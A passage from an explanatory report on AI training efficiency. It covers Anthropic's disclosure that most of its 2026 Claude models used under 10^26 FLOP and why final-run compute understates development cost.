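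The estimate is based on the benchmark scores of finished models. A better reward or a better set of worked solutions raises those scores, so it counts as an efficiency gain, just like a better network design or cleaner pretraining text. The factor of six therefore can't be credited to pretraining alone. It also may not apply to every task, since improvements in reinforcement learning help most where a program can check the answer.

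Anthropic's disclosure about compute is consistent with large gains in efficiency. Kaplan states that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (about 320 times the compute for GPT-3), including some that were the most capable available at the time. Outside estimates had typically been higher. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the lower figure to rapid progress in methods, which has made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks a developer might even stay among the leaders without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

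Anthropic has not said how it divided that compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the disclosure doesn't show which stage became more efficient. The falling loss shows that pretraining improved within the limit. The three Sonnet models show that later training improved as well, because their scores rose while their loss stayed the same.

A model can be expensive to develop even if its final training run is small. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Much of this compute goes into finding the methods that the final run uses, so a count of the operations in that run leaves it out.
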